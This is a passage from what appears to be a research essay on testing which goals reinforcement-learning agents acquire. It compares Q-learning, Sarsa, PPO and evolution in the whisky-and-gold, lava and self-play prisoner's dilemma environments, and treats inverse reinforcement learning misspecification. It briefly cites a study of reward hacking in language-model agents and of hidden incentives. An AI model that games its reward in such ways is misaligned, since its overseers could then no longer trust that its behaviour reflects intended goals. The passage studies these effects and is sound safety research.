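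Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so any one of them might have turned out differently with another seed. They argue that training many agents on similar histories makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but not for individual agents. The same design would suit a comparison of algorithms. Without distractors, they used 108 training histories, and a researcher could train a DQN agent on each and compare it with the matching PPO agent. A single pair would be weak evidence, but a consistent difference across all 108 would be hard to attribute to seeds. The researcher would have to decide what to do with DQN's memory of past experience, from which it continues to learn. If the memory is kept for the second stage, the DQN agent will still be training on the first goal after the PPO agent has stopped, and its old preferences may persist for that reason alone.

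## Test cases in which the learning algorithm changes the objective or the reading

In a few very small environments, researchers have trained agents on the same reward with different learning algorithms and can explain why the agents behaved differently. In some cases, the algorithms optimise different objectives. In others, they optimise the same objective but learn in different ways, and that difference affects the results of a test of the agents' goals. Because researchers know the explanation, they can use these cases to check a measure of acquired goals before applying it to agents whose goals are unknown.

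### An agent that can damage itself

Most learning algorithms assume that the agent executes the action it chooses. A robot with a damaged motor breaks this assumption, since it may choose to drive forward and turn instead. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several algorithms learn under such conditions. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of an environment by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state and a discount factor γ. They then add a function

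P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. In a healthy robot this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy assigns to the action. In a damaged one it may not. The framework, which they call a modified-action Markov decision process, also covers a supervisor who interrupts or overrides an agent.

Without damage, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. With damage, they can lead to different policies.

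The simplest objective is reward maximisation, finding the policy with the highest expected return in the environment as it is, including the damage. Evolution strategies follow this objective because they run whole policies and compare their rewards. By Proposition 1, a policy meets the objective if and only if it is optimal for the modified environment.

Q-learning looks instead for action values that satisfy the Bellman equation,

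Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. P_A appears nowhere in this equation. By Proposition 2, the solution is therefore the optimal policy for the environment without damage, even though the agent learned from experience with damage.

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the best next action with one that reflects the agent's own behaviour:

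Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

With damage, there are two ways to pick a′. Virtual Sarsa samples it from the policy π, so a′ is an action the agent would choose. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent executes, which follows P_A. If the agent always chooses the action with the highest value, Virtual Sarsa has the same solution as Q-learning and also ignores the damage (Proposition 3). Empirical Sarsa's values are the true values of the agent's policy in the damaged environment, whatever that policy is (Proposition 4). But the agent still picks its current action as though it were certain to execute it, so Empirical Sarsa accounts for damage to later actions but ignores damage to the current one. Langlois and Everitt also construct an environment in which Empirical Sarsa's two requirements contradict each other, so no solution exists.

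An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows the difference. A robot can reach its goal, worth 50, by crossing rough ground or by going around it. Crossing earns an extra 5 but damages a motor. On the next square, the robot must drive forward to reach the goal, and turning there ends the episode with nothing. A damaged robot executes the wrong one of these two actions half the time.

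| Algorithm | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 5 + 50 = 55 | 50 | Cross |
| Virtual Sarsa | 5 + 50 = 55 | 50 | Cross |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 + 25 = 30 | 50 | Go round |
| Evolution strategy | 30 (average return) | 50 (average return) | Go round |

The Q-learning robot predicts a return of 55 but gets 30 on average, and more experience does not correct the prediction. Q-learning records a turn that earned nothing when the damaged motor turns the robot, and a forward move that earned 50 when the robot drives forward. Both records are accurate, but no entry in the table of values reflects that choosing to go forward produces a turn half the time.

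The result depends on which action the program records, so one line of code can make a Q-learning agent behave differently from an evolved one. If the program stored the chosen action, going forward with a damaged motor would earn 25 on average, crossing would be worth 30 and the Q-learning robot would go round. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can make this change when the executed action depends only on what the policy does in the current state.

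Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in a version of the whisky and gold environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent crosses a small grid to reach gold worth 50. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5, but after drinking it the agent acts at random 90% of the time. They shrank the grid to 4 by 2 squares and, because random steps do little harm in such a small space, made most of those steps lead away from the gold. After training, the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents headed for the whisky, while agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES avoided it. All runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another.

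Leike and colleagues had attributed the whisky drinking to the difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, including its random exploration, while an off-policy algorithm learns the value of some other policy, usually the best one. But agents trained with Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, also drink the whisky, so this distinction is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

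Empirical Sarsa and evolution learned different policies in another experiment. The agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The more probable its policy makes an action, the less often the agent executes that action (P_A is proportional to exp(−3π)). Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on the action worth 1, so they seldom executed it and averaged a reward of −0.46. Choosing at random would have averaged 0. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, divided its probability between the two better actions and averaged −0.54.

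Langlois and Everitt write that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms, but leave its analysis to future work. PPO, like REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method, so we cannot use the propositions to predict what a PPO agent would do. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a table with a separate value for every action in every state. They further assume that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, which damage can prevent.

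Whether the Q-learning robot has the same goal as the evolved one depends on which candidate goals are compared. If the candidates are whisky and gold, it seems fair to say that the two robots share a goal and that the Q-learning robot only has a false belief about its motor. A choice test that recorded first arrivals would classify it as a whisky-seeker, although it values the whisky at a tenth of the gold and heads for the gold straight afterwards. But if the candidates are "return with the damage" and "return without it", the two robots pursue different goals. The Q-learning robot's false belief is also unusual in that no amount of evidence corrects it.

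### Whisky and lava with neural networks

Leike and colleagues trained networks on a set of gridworlds with two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. They ran 20 seeds for a million steps each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Discarding runs makes average returns less noisy, but it would be a mistake in a study of goals, because a run with a low return may be the one in which the agent acquired an unusual goal.

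The whisky environment could not be used to compare Rainbow with A2C because, in the original version, whisky raises an epsilon-greedy agent's exploration rate to 0.9, and A2C has no such rate. Leike and colleagues instead ran Rainbow twice, once with its usual Q-learning update and once with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version avoided it, as in the later tabular experiments. Since the two versions differed only in the update rule, this is unusually clean evidence that a learning algorithm can change what a network learns to do.

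It also shows that an algorithm's name gives too little detail to compare results. Two researchers could both report on "Rainbow" and reach opposite conclusions because they used a different number of steps in each update. Rainbow normally updates its values from the rewards of several consecutive steps, but Leike and colleagues reduced this to one. They report that with three steps the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. A one-step update adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, as if the drunk agent could simply take it. A three-step update first counts three rewards that the agent actually received, most of them while drunk, and so comes closer to the whisky's true effect on reward.

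Both Rainbow and A2C agents were run in the lava world, which tests distribution shift. The agent has to cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. In the test, the bridge is one square higher or lower than in training. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, losing 100 points over 100 steps. The 6-point difference is not evidence about their goals, because both kinds of agent had lost the competence that goal misgeneralization requires.

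Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of these gridworlds, without training the models on them. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. All four models came close to the maximum of about 45 in the whisky and gold world, but in the shifted lava world they averaged between −55 and −7, where the maximum is about 40. Two episodes with GPT-5-mini suggest why. In one it went round the lava and reached the goal, and in the other it misjudged whether it was level with the gap and walked into the lava. These models had never learned the bridge's old position, so their low scores reflect how well they read the grid, not habits from training.

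In another of these environments, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the agent has to be unpredictable. A2C learned a random policy. Rainbow always assigned the highest value to walking upwards into a wall, and it relied on the random actions of epsilon-greedy exploration to move it left or right. This worked until training had reduced the rate of random actions to 1%. If an experimenter made every agent take its highest-valued action so that the comparison was fair, the Rainbow agent would walk into the wall forever and appear to have no interest in either box.

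### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Two algorithms may also differ in how far ahead their agents look. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test for this in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| Last move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
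|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current move and lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per move, and one that always defects earns −1/2 per move from its second move on. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the immediate reward should count. A learner passes the test if it defects, and they call such a learner myopic.

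REINFORCE agents passed the test because they almost never cooperated. When Krueger and colleagues put the same learner inside population-based training, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and discount factor stayed the same. Population-based training trains many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The agents cooperated more when populations were large and intervals were short.

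When the interval is long, there is an obvious reason for agents to cooperate. The procedure ranks them by their reward on the last move of the interval, and an agent that has been cooperating up to then gets more. But some agents cooperated even when the interval was a single move. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2, and the procedure replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next move, the second agent earns 1/2, because the previous move in its own game was cooperation, while the first earns −1/2. The procedure therefore replaces the first defector with a copy of the second and leaves the cooperators alone. On the move after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and cooperators start to replace them.

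To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximises total reward over the interval. Agents trained this way cooperated only when the interval was longer than one move, as we would expect if the outer layer had lengthened their horizon.

Q-learning can fail the test even without an outer layer. When agents took random actions 10% of the time, 10 of 30 learned to cooperate on most moves. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to set the first state to cooperation and give the agents one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect.

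This happens because the agent estimates the value of each action by averaging all the rewards that followed it. An agent that mostly cooperates will occasionally defect by accident and earn 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 from the second time on, until the estimate falls and it returns to cooperation. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 moves, though Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it lasts forever.

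They also removed most of the cooperation with a method they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every move, so that another learner receives the benefit of its cooperation. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated on more than half of its moves. Cooperation under population-based training was close to the baseline level, except with a population of 10 and an interval of one move, where it still reached 20%.

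A test after training could not have distinguished these cases. The agent in this game observes nothing, and in the REINFORCE experiments its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting. If population-based training and Q-learning both produce an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, the two agents behave identically. Only evidence from training can show that one came from selection over a longer horizon and the other from distorted estimates.

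### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists who study animal learning face a similar problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects the food, or out of habit. Moving the food would do little to tell these apart, so psychologists change its value instead. This approach, called outcome devaluation or revaluation, goes back to experiments by Adams and Dickinson (1981).

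*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers. Next they return both levers but deliver no food, so the animal cannot learn anything new about what each lever brings. If it now prefers the lever for the flavour not paired with illness, its behaviour depends on the outcome it expects. If it presses both levers equally, it is acting from habit. The second lever is there to rule out a general loss of motivation, which would reduce pressing on both.

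Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) interpreted these results in terms of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner predicts the outcome of each action and looks up what that outcome is currently worth, so a change in worth affects its next choice. A model-free learner, such as Q-learning, stores only the value of the action. In the maze from earlier sections, a Q-learning agent might give the left corridor a value of 1.0 because it leads to cheese. If the cheese becomes worthless, the stored value stays at 1.0 until the agent goes left and reaches the worthless cheese. PPO and evolution produce policies with the same limitation.

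All of these agents will therefore keep going to the cheese, including those that sought nothing else. A revaluation test of goals would suggest that the planner cared about cheese and the other agents didn't, even if they had all acquired the same goal. A similar difference can appear within a single animal. Akam and colleagues report that learned actions are at first sensitive to devaluation but can become insensitive after extensive training. It would be odd to conclude that the animal had lost interest in food, or had come to want food that makes it ill.

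Revaluation is still informative when behaviour changes. If an agent stops going to the cheese after only the cheese has lost its value, but still goes to the corner when the corner is the target, its expectation of cheese was guiding it. If its behaviour doesn't change, the agent may never have sought the cheese, or it may be unable to use the information that the cheese has lost its value.

Experimenters can tell people that an outcome has lost its value, but they have no equivalent way to inform a trained network with fixed weights. In the slips-of-action task described in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025), participants first learn which responses earn points, then see some of the outcomes crossed out and have to stop responding to the cues for those outcomes. With artificial agents, an experimenter could edit a planner's reward model, but a PPO or DQN agent would need further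 training, for example in a separate room where cheese earns nothing. If the agent uses a network rather than a lookup table, this training could also change how it responds to cheese in the maze. A model-free agent might then pass the test because images of the room and the maze look alike, without predicting any outcome.

### The two-step task

Revaluation gives an experimenter one measurement per change of value. The two-step task gives hundreds because the chances of reward change constantly. On each trial the subject, human or simulated, first chooses between A and B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and B does the reverse. In either state the subject makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

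Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in state b and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again, whereas a planner credits state b and tends to switch to B, which leads there more reliably. Researchers record how often subjects repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and reward. If a reward makes subjects more likely to repeat the choice after a common transition but less likely after a rare one, they conclude that the subjects are planning. Researchers still use the task for this purpose, for instance in five samples that *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025) draws on.

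Both learners pursue the same rewards in this task, so it makes a good control for a measure of goals. The measure should return the same result for both, even though they respond to a rewarded rare transition in opposite ways. On the original version, they also earn almost the same amount. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-free learner got a reward on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning brings no advantage here.

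Akam and colleagues then simplified the task to make planning worthwhile. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, there was no second choice, and the two states had reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, which swapped every 50 trials. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. But the model-free learner now also looked like a planner in the standard analysis, even though its updates ignored transitions.

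The model-free learner appears to plan for a statistical reason. A first choice is correct if it usually leads to the better state. After a correct choice, 80% of trials end with either a reward following a common transition or no reward following a rare one (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). After an incorrect choice, only 20% do. The learner is most likely to choose correctly when its values already strongly favour that action, and it will then probably repeat the action whatever happens. So after trials with those two endings, the learner would mostly have repeated its choice anyway. When Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct, the apparent sign of planning disappeared for the model-free learner but remained for the planner.

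Even after this correction, other agents that don't plan can look like planners. One simulated agent treated the location of the last reward as a cue and learned by model-free methods to choose A after a reward in state a and B after a reward in state b. This looks like planning from one trial to the next, but the agent's choices depend only on the most recent trial, whereas a planner's also reflect earlier ones. Another agent used all past rewards to estimate which state was currently better, and always responded to that estimate in the same way. It earned as much reward as the planner and showed nearly the same pattern over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell this agent from the planner only by fitting models of both to 100,000 simulated trials, while people usually do about 200.

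They doubt that this undermines most of the human studies, because participants learn the structure of the task from instructions and have little time to discover such shortcuts. Animals with long training and artificial agents trained for millions of steps do have the time. One remedy is to change, during the experiment, which state A and B usually lead to, which breaks the link between where a reward was found and the best next choice. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) used a version of the task in which such changes were signalled. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a planner that selects whole sequences of actions can look model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) examines this possibility.

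Experimenters know the learning algorithm of an agent they trained, as nobody does for a rat, but the algorithm may not tell them whether to expect the agent to pass a revaluation test. A network with memory, trained by a model-free algorithm, could learn to track which state is better and respond to changes much as a planner does.

### Which differences are differences of objective

We can decide whether two algorithms pursue different objectives by imagining that the environment stays fixed and both learn for as long as they need. After the cheese becomes worthless, a Q-learning agent that continues to learn will eventually stop visiting it, as the planner does. In the two-step task with fixed chances of reward, both kinds of learner come to favour the same first choice. Their earlier behaviour differed because of how quickly, or by what route, new information affected it, so it is a mistake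 to interpret that disagreement as a difference in goals.

When the agent's actuators are damaged, the disagreement between Q-learning and an evolution strategy is permanent, because they solve different problems and so converge on different policies. REINFORCE with a discount of zero and REINFORCE inside an outer layer that maximises reward over several moves also converge on different policies for this reason. Population-based training with an interval of one move is harder to classify, because it compares rewards only on a single move yet retains cooperators. Q-learning's cooperation looks more like an estimation error.

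These cases give the following answers for a measure to reproduce:

| Agents to compare | What a sound measure should find |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and an evolution strategy, with damage | Different objectives |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, with damage | The same objective |
| REINFORCE with and without an outer layer over several moves | Different horizons |
| Q-learning agents that cooperate and defect at discount zero | The same objective, with different value estimates |
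| Rainbow and A2C in the shifted lava world | No goal, because neither is competent |
| A planner and a model-free learner after revaluation, or in the two-step task | The same goal |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are especially useful for checking numerical comparability. Q-learning is off-policy and Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but with enough experience they arrive at identical action values. If both agents then use the same action rule, any difference in the scores a measure gives them must come from something other than their goals. An experimenter could run this check in a few minutes on a small grid before trying the measure on networks, where the two algorithms are not guaranteed to reach the same values.

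## Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumed rule for choosing actions

How often an agent chooses each option depends on both what it values and how it picks actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to separate the two by inferring a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. To do this, the experimenter must assume how an agent with a given reward function would act, an assumption called the behavioural model. This assumption causes most of the problems when comparing learning algorithms, because agents trained with different algorithms turn rewards into actions in different ways.

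### From behaviour to a reward

The experimenter runs the trained agent through a set of mazes, as in a choice test, but records which action it takes in each state. If the network outputs action probabilities, the experimenter can read them directly. The experimenter then chooses a behavioural model, which also requires a discount factor and a transition function (the probabilities of moving between states). A program searches for a reward function under which the model would produce the recorded behaviour. It might start with a reward of 1 for the cheese and 0 for the corner, calculate how an agent with that reward would behave, compare this with the record, then adjust the reward and repeat until the two agree. The result is a reward for every possible step or, if the experimenter restricts the search, one for the cheese and one for the corner.

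According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. Let Q* stand for the action values of the best policy. The optimality model assumes that the agent takes only the best actions:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max Q*(s, b),

where the maximum is over all actions b. This resembles a Q-learning agent that has learned accurate values and always takes the action with the highest one. It also fits an evolved agent that always takes the action with the highest output, provided that evolution found the best policy.

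Boltzmann-rationality assumes that the agent chooses by a softmax over the same values:

π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/τ),

where τ is the temperature. A DQN agent that samples its actions in this way comes close, because Q-learning estimates Q*.

The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + τH(π(sₜ)))],

where γ is the discount factor and H(π(sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy in state sₜ. This is the objective of soft actor-critic with a fixed weight on entropy, so the policy is again a softmax, but over action values that include future entropy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define these "soft" values as follows:

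Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γτ ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/τ)].

The two softmax models can rank the same actions differently. Suppose one corridor leads straight to a reward of 1. Another gives a reward of 0.9 and opens into a room with three exits, none of which gives any further reward. With τ = 1 and no discounting, the choice of exits adds ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to the second corridor's soft value, raising it to 2.0. An agent that chooses by soft value therefore takes the second corridor 73% of the time. An experimenter who assumed Boltzmann-rationality would infer that the second corridor is worth 1.0 more than the first, although it is worth 0.1 less.

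PPO doesn't match any of the three models exactly. It samples from its policy, but the probabilities are not a softmax over Q*, and its optional entropy bonus is not part of the return. Skalse and Abate were concerned with human preferences, so these pairings of models with algorithms are inferred from what each algorithm optimises, not from experiments.

### One reward, several readings

If an agent chooses only once, between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the two softmax models agree because there are no later steps. A softmax agent chooses the better action with probability 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.1 chooses it with probability 0.95. If an experimenter assumes temperature 1 for all three agents, the inferred difference in reward equals the score gap from the choice tests. The inferred differences are 1.0, 2.0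 and 2.94, although the agents have the same reward.

Varying the true gap shows that these errors are of different kinds:

| Agent | Inferred gap if the true gap is 0.1 | If it is 1 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

For the agent at temperature 0.5, IRL always estimates the gap at twice its true size, and multiplying the estimate by the temperature corrects it. No correction can recover the gap for the epsilon-greedy agent, because that agent's choices do not depend on the size of the gap.

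With a policy-gradient agent, the inferred gap depends on how long the agent trained. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions with one adjustable score each, chooses by a softmax over the scores at temperature 1, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward with a learning rate of 0.01. If the scores start out equal and the true gap is 1, the inferred gap reaches 1.0 after about 220 updates, 2.0 after about 560 and 3.0 after about 1,300, and it keeps growing as long as training continues. PPO limits the size of each update and uses a network instead of two scores, but it also tends to make a better action ever more probable. An experimenter who trained a PPO agent for longer than a softmax DQN agent could therefore infer a stronger goal for the PPO agent, even if both were trained on the same reward.

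### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer the action rule together with the reward instead of assuming a behavioural model. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy, so that the agent's behaviour is p(R). The planner covers everything between reward and behaviour, including mistakes and biases. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

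By their Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Suppose an agent runs to the top-right corner in every test maze. It might have a reward for reaching the corner and pursue it well. But the same behaviour is also compatible with a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always runs to the corner, or with a penalty for reaching the corner and a planner that always picks the worst available action.

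Observing the agent in more mazes does not remove this ambiguity, because a planner that always chooses the worst action can account for the agent's behaviour in every maze. Someone who acts on the inferred reward risks a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. More mazes can help with a more familiar ambiguity, in which several rewards have the same best policy, because those rewards may call for different behaviour in other mazes.

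Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably select the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. For any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as a zero reward and a planner that ignores it. The absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits (Proposition 7). Similarly, a short piece of code can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise where it used to maximise (Proposition 8). Both results assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly; in a contrived language, the sensible pair could be the shortest.

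Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but their reasons concern people. A realistic planner for a person would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what that person will pay for wine and for chocolate. The conjecture is less well supported for trained agents, whose action rule may take up three lines of code, although describing a network's mistakes in unfamiliar mazes could take many more. The sign-reversal argument does not depend on this conjecture, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a trained agent that seeks the corner from one that tries to avoid it and always fails.

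The experimenter knows in advance one pair that fits a trained agent's policy. Its planner is the training procedure, including the seed and training mazes, and its reward is the training reward. When PPO produces an agent that runs to the corner after training with cheese there, the pair "PPO in those mazes, with a reward for cheese" reproduces the policy perfectly, but it doesn't show whether the agent seeks the cheese or the corner. To call the corner its goal, the experimenter has to prefer explanations in which the agent pursues its reward competently in the test mazes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such preferences normative assumptions, because no amount of observation can supply them. The requirement in Shah and colleagues' definition that the agent can be viewed as performing a task well is one such assumption. An experimenter comparing algorithms has to make the same normative assumptions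 for every agent, because otherwise a difference between the inferred rewards may only reflect a difference between the assumptions.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

An experimenter's behavioural model will usually be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors still leave the inferred reward correct, by two standards. The looser standard requires the inferred and true rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

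| Assumed model | Agents for which the best policies come out right | Agents for which the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rationality | Any that sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Softmax over Q* at any temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Causal entropy maximisers with any weight on entropy |
| Optimality | Only those that fit the model exactly and take every tied best action | None in general, even if the model is right |

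The condition in the first row covers agents from more than one algorithm. Epsilon-greedy and softmax Q-learning agents with accurate values both satisfy it, so an experimenter who assumes Boltzmann-rationality for both will correctly infer which actions are optimal for each agent's goal. An agent that never takes some actions doesn't meet the formal condition, but Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable IRL algorithms to handle this by treating those actions as very improbable.

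IRL may still rank the options below the best one incorrectly. Suppose a junction has three corridors worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent takes the best corridor 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. IRL with an assumed temperature of 1 places the best corridor 3.33 above the other two and treats those two as equal, which falls short of ordinal comparability. If the corridor worth 0.8 led to the corner and the one worth 0 led to a bare wall, the experimenter would conclude that the agent values the corner no more than the wall.

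Some agents do not meet even the looser standard. The soft actor-critic agent with the three exits usually chose the corridor with the lower reward. A Sarsa agent can also fail, because the values it learns take its own random actions into account. Next to lava, it may prefer a longer, safer route, even though Q*, which is calculated without random actions, is higher for the short one. An experimenter might then infer that the Sarsa agent has a reward for staying away from the lava and the Q-learning agent does not, although both trained on the same reward.

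None of the three models is robust to a wrong transition function or discount factor. This could distort a comparison of the two robots from the earlier example. The Q-learning robot crossed the rough ground, which halved its chance of reaching the goal, and the evolved robot went round. Suppose an experimenter knows that the goal is worth 50, assumes optimality and correctly includes the damage in the transition function. The experimenter doesn't know the reward for the rough ground, x, which is actually 5 for both robots. Crossing returns x + 25 on average, and going round returns 50. The experimenter would wrongly infer from the Q-learning robot that x is at least 25, and correctly infer from the evolved robot that x is at most 25.

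The discount factor can cause a similar problem. Q-learning discounts later rewards, whereas an evolution strategy often scores each candidate by its undiscounted total reward. If the experimenter used the same discount factor for both agents, it would be wrong for at least one of them.

### When a small error has a large effect

The 2023 theorems classify an inferred reward as right or wrong but don't measure how wrong it is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this error as a distance between two rewards. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs. The paper shows that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

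Skalse and Abate also show that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does in both softmax models, some opposite rewards always lead to almost the same behaviour. In the two-action example at temperature 1, a gap of 0.01 in favour of the first action makes the agent choose it 50.25% of the time, and a gap of 0.01 in favour of the second reduces this to 49.75%. An experimenter would need to record roughly 150,000 choices to distinguish either figure from 50% with 95% confidence. They accept that this is not very worrying in itself, since few agents have rewards so close to zero. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding a large component that contributes equally to every policy's return can bring any tiny reward up to the required size without affecting behaviour.

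They also show that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to an error of at least 0.5 in the reward. Suppose an agent can go directly to the exit or take a two-step detour. It goes directly, and its real discount factor is 0.95, but the experimenter assumes 0.99. The obvious reward function to infer gives 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Another gives 1 for the direct route, 49.5 for the first step of the detour and −50 for the second. At a discount factor of 0.99, this makes the detour worth 49.5 − 0.99 × 50 = 0, so both functions explain the behaviour equally well. At 0.95, the second function makes the detour worth 49.5 − 0.95 × 50 = 2, which is more than the direct route, so an experimenter who chose it would have the agent's preference backwards. If the assumed discount factor were closer to the real one, larger rewards and penalties on the detour would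 have the same effect.

Different reward functions can also lead to the same behavior because of the transition function. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where, on slippery ground, an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. An agent on slippery ground would behave identically under both, but on firm ground it would receive 1 for going right under the first and −1 under the second.

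IRL can tolerate a completely wrong temperature but not a tiny change in the policy, because the kind of change matters more than its size. Changing the temperature can alter choice rates a great deal, as it did at the junction, but it never makes the worse action the more probable one. If the experimenter has the temperature wrong, every inferred reward is scaled by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. A change in an action's probability from 50.25% to 49.75% is tiny, but it reverses which action the agent prefers. The 2023 theorem covers only changes of temperature, whereas the 2024 theorem covers every small change, including those that reverse a preference. The 2024 paper restates the earlier result as an error of exactly zero when the temperature is wrong.

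The theorems describe the worst case, for finite environments and unlimited data, and the worst case may require strange rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could rule out some of the counterexamples, as long as the true reward remains among those allowed. In a maze, the experimenter might allow only one reward for reaching the cheese and one for reaching the corner. The detour with its reward of 49.5 and penalty of 50 is then impossible, and the wrong discount factor has a more modest effect. If the cheese gives a reward of 1 and is ten steps away, its value to an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An experimenter who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 expects a value of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and therefore infers that the reward is only 0.66. This error of a third could still change the order of two similar goals, but it would shrink if the assumed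 discount factor were more accurate. Some experimental evidence also supports a gradual effect. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which used several models of human behaviour and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that reducing the misspecification reduces the error.

### Learning the behavioural model from other agents

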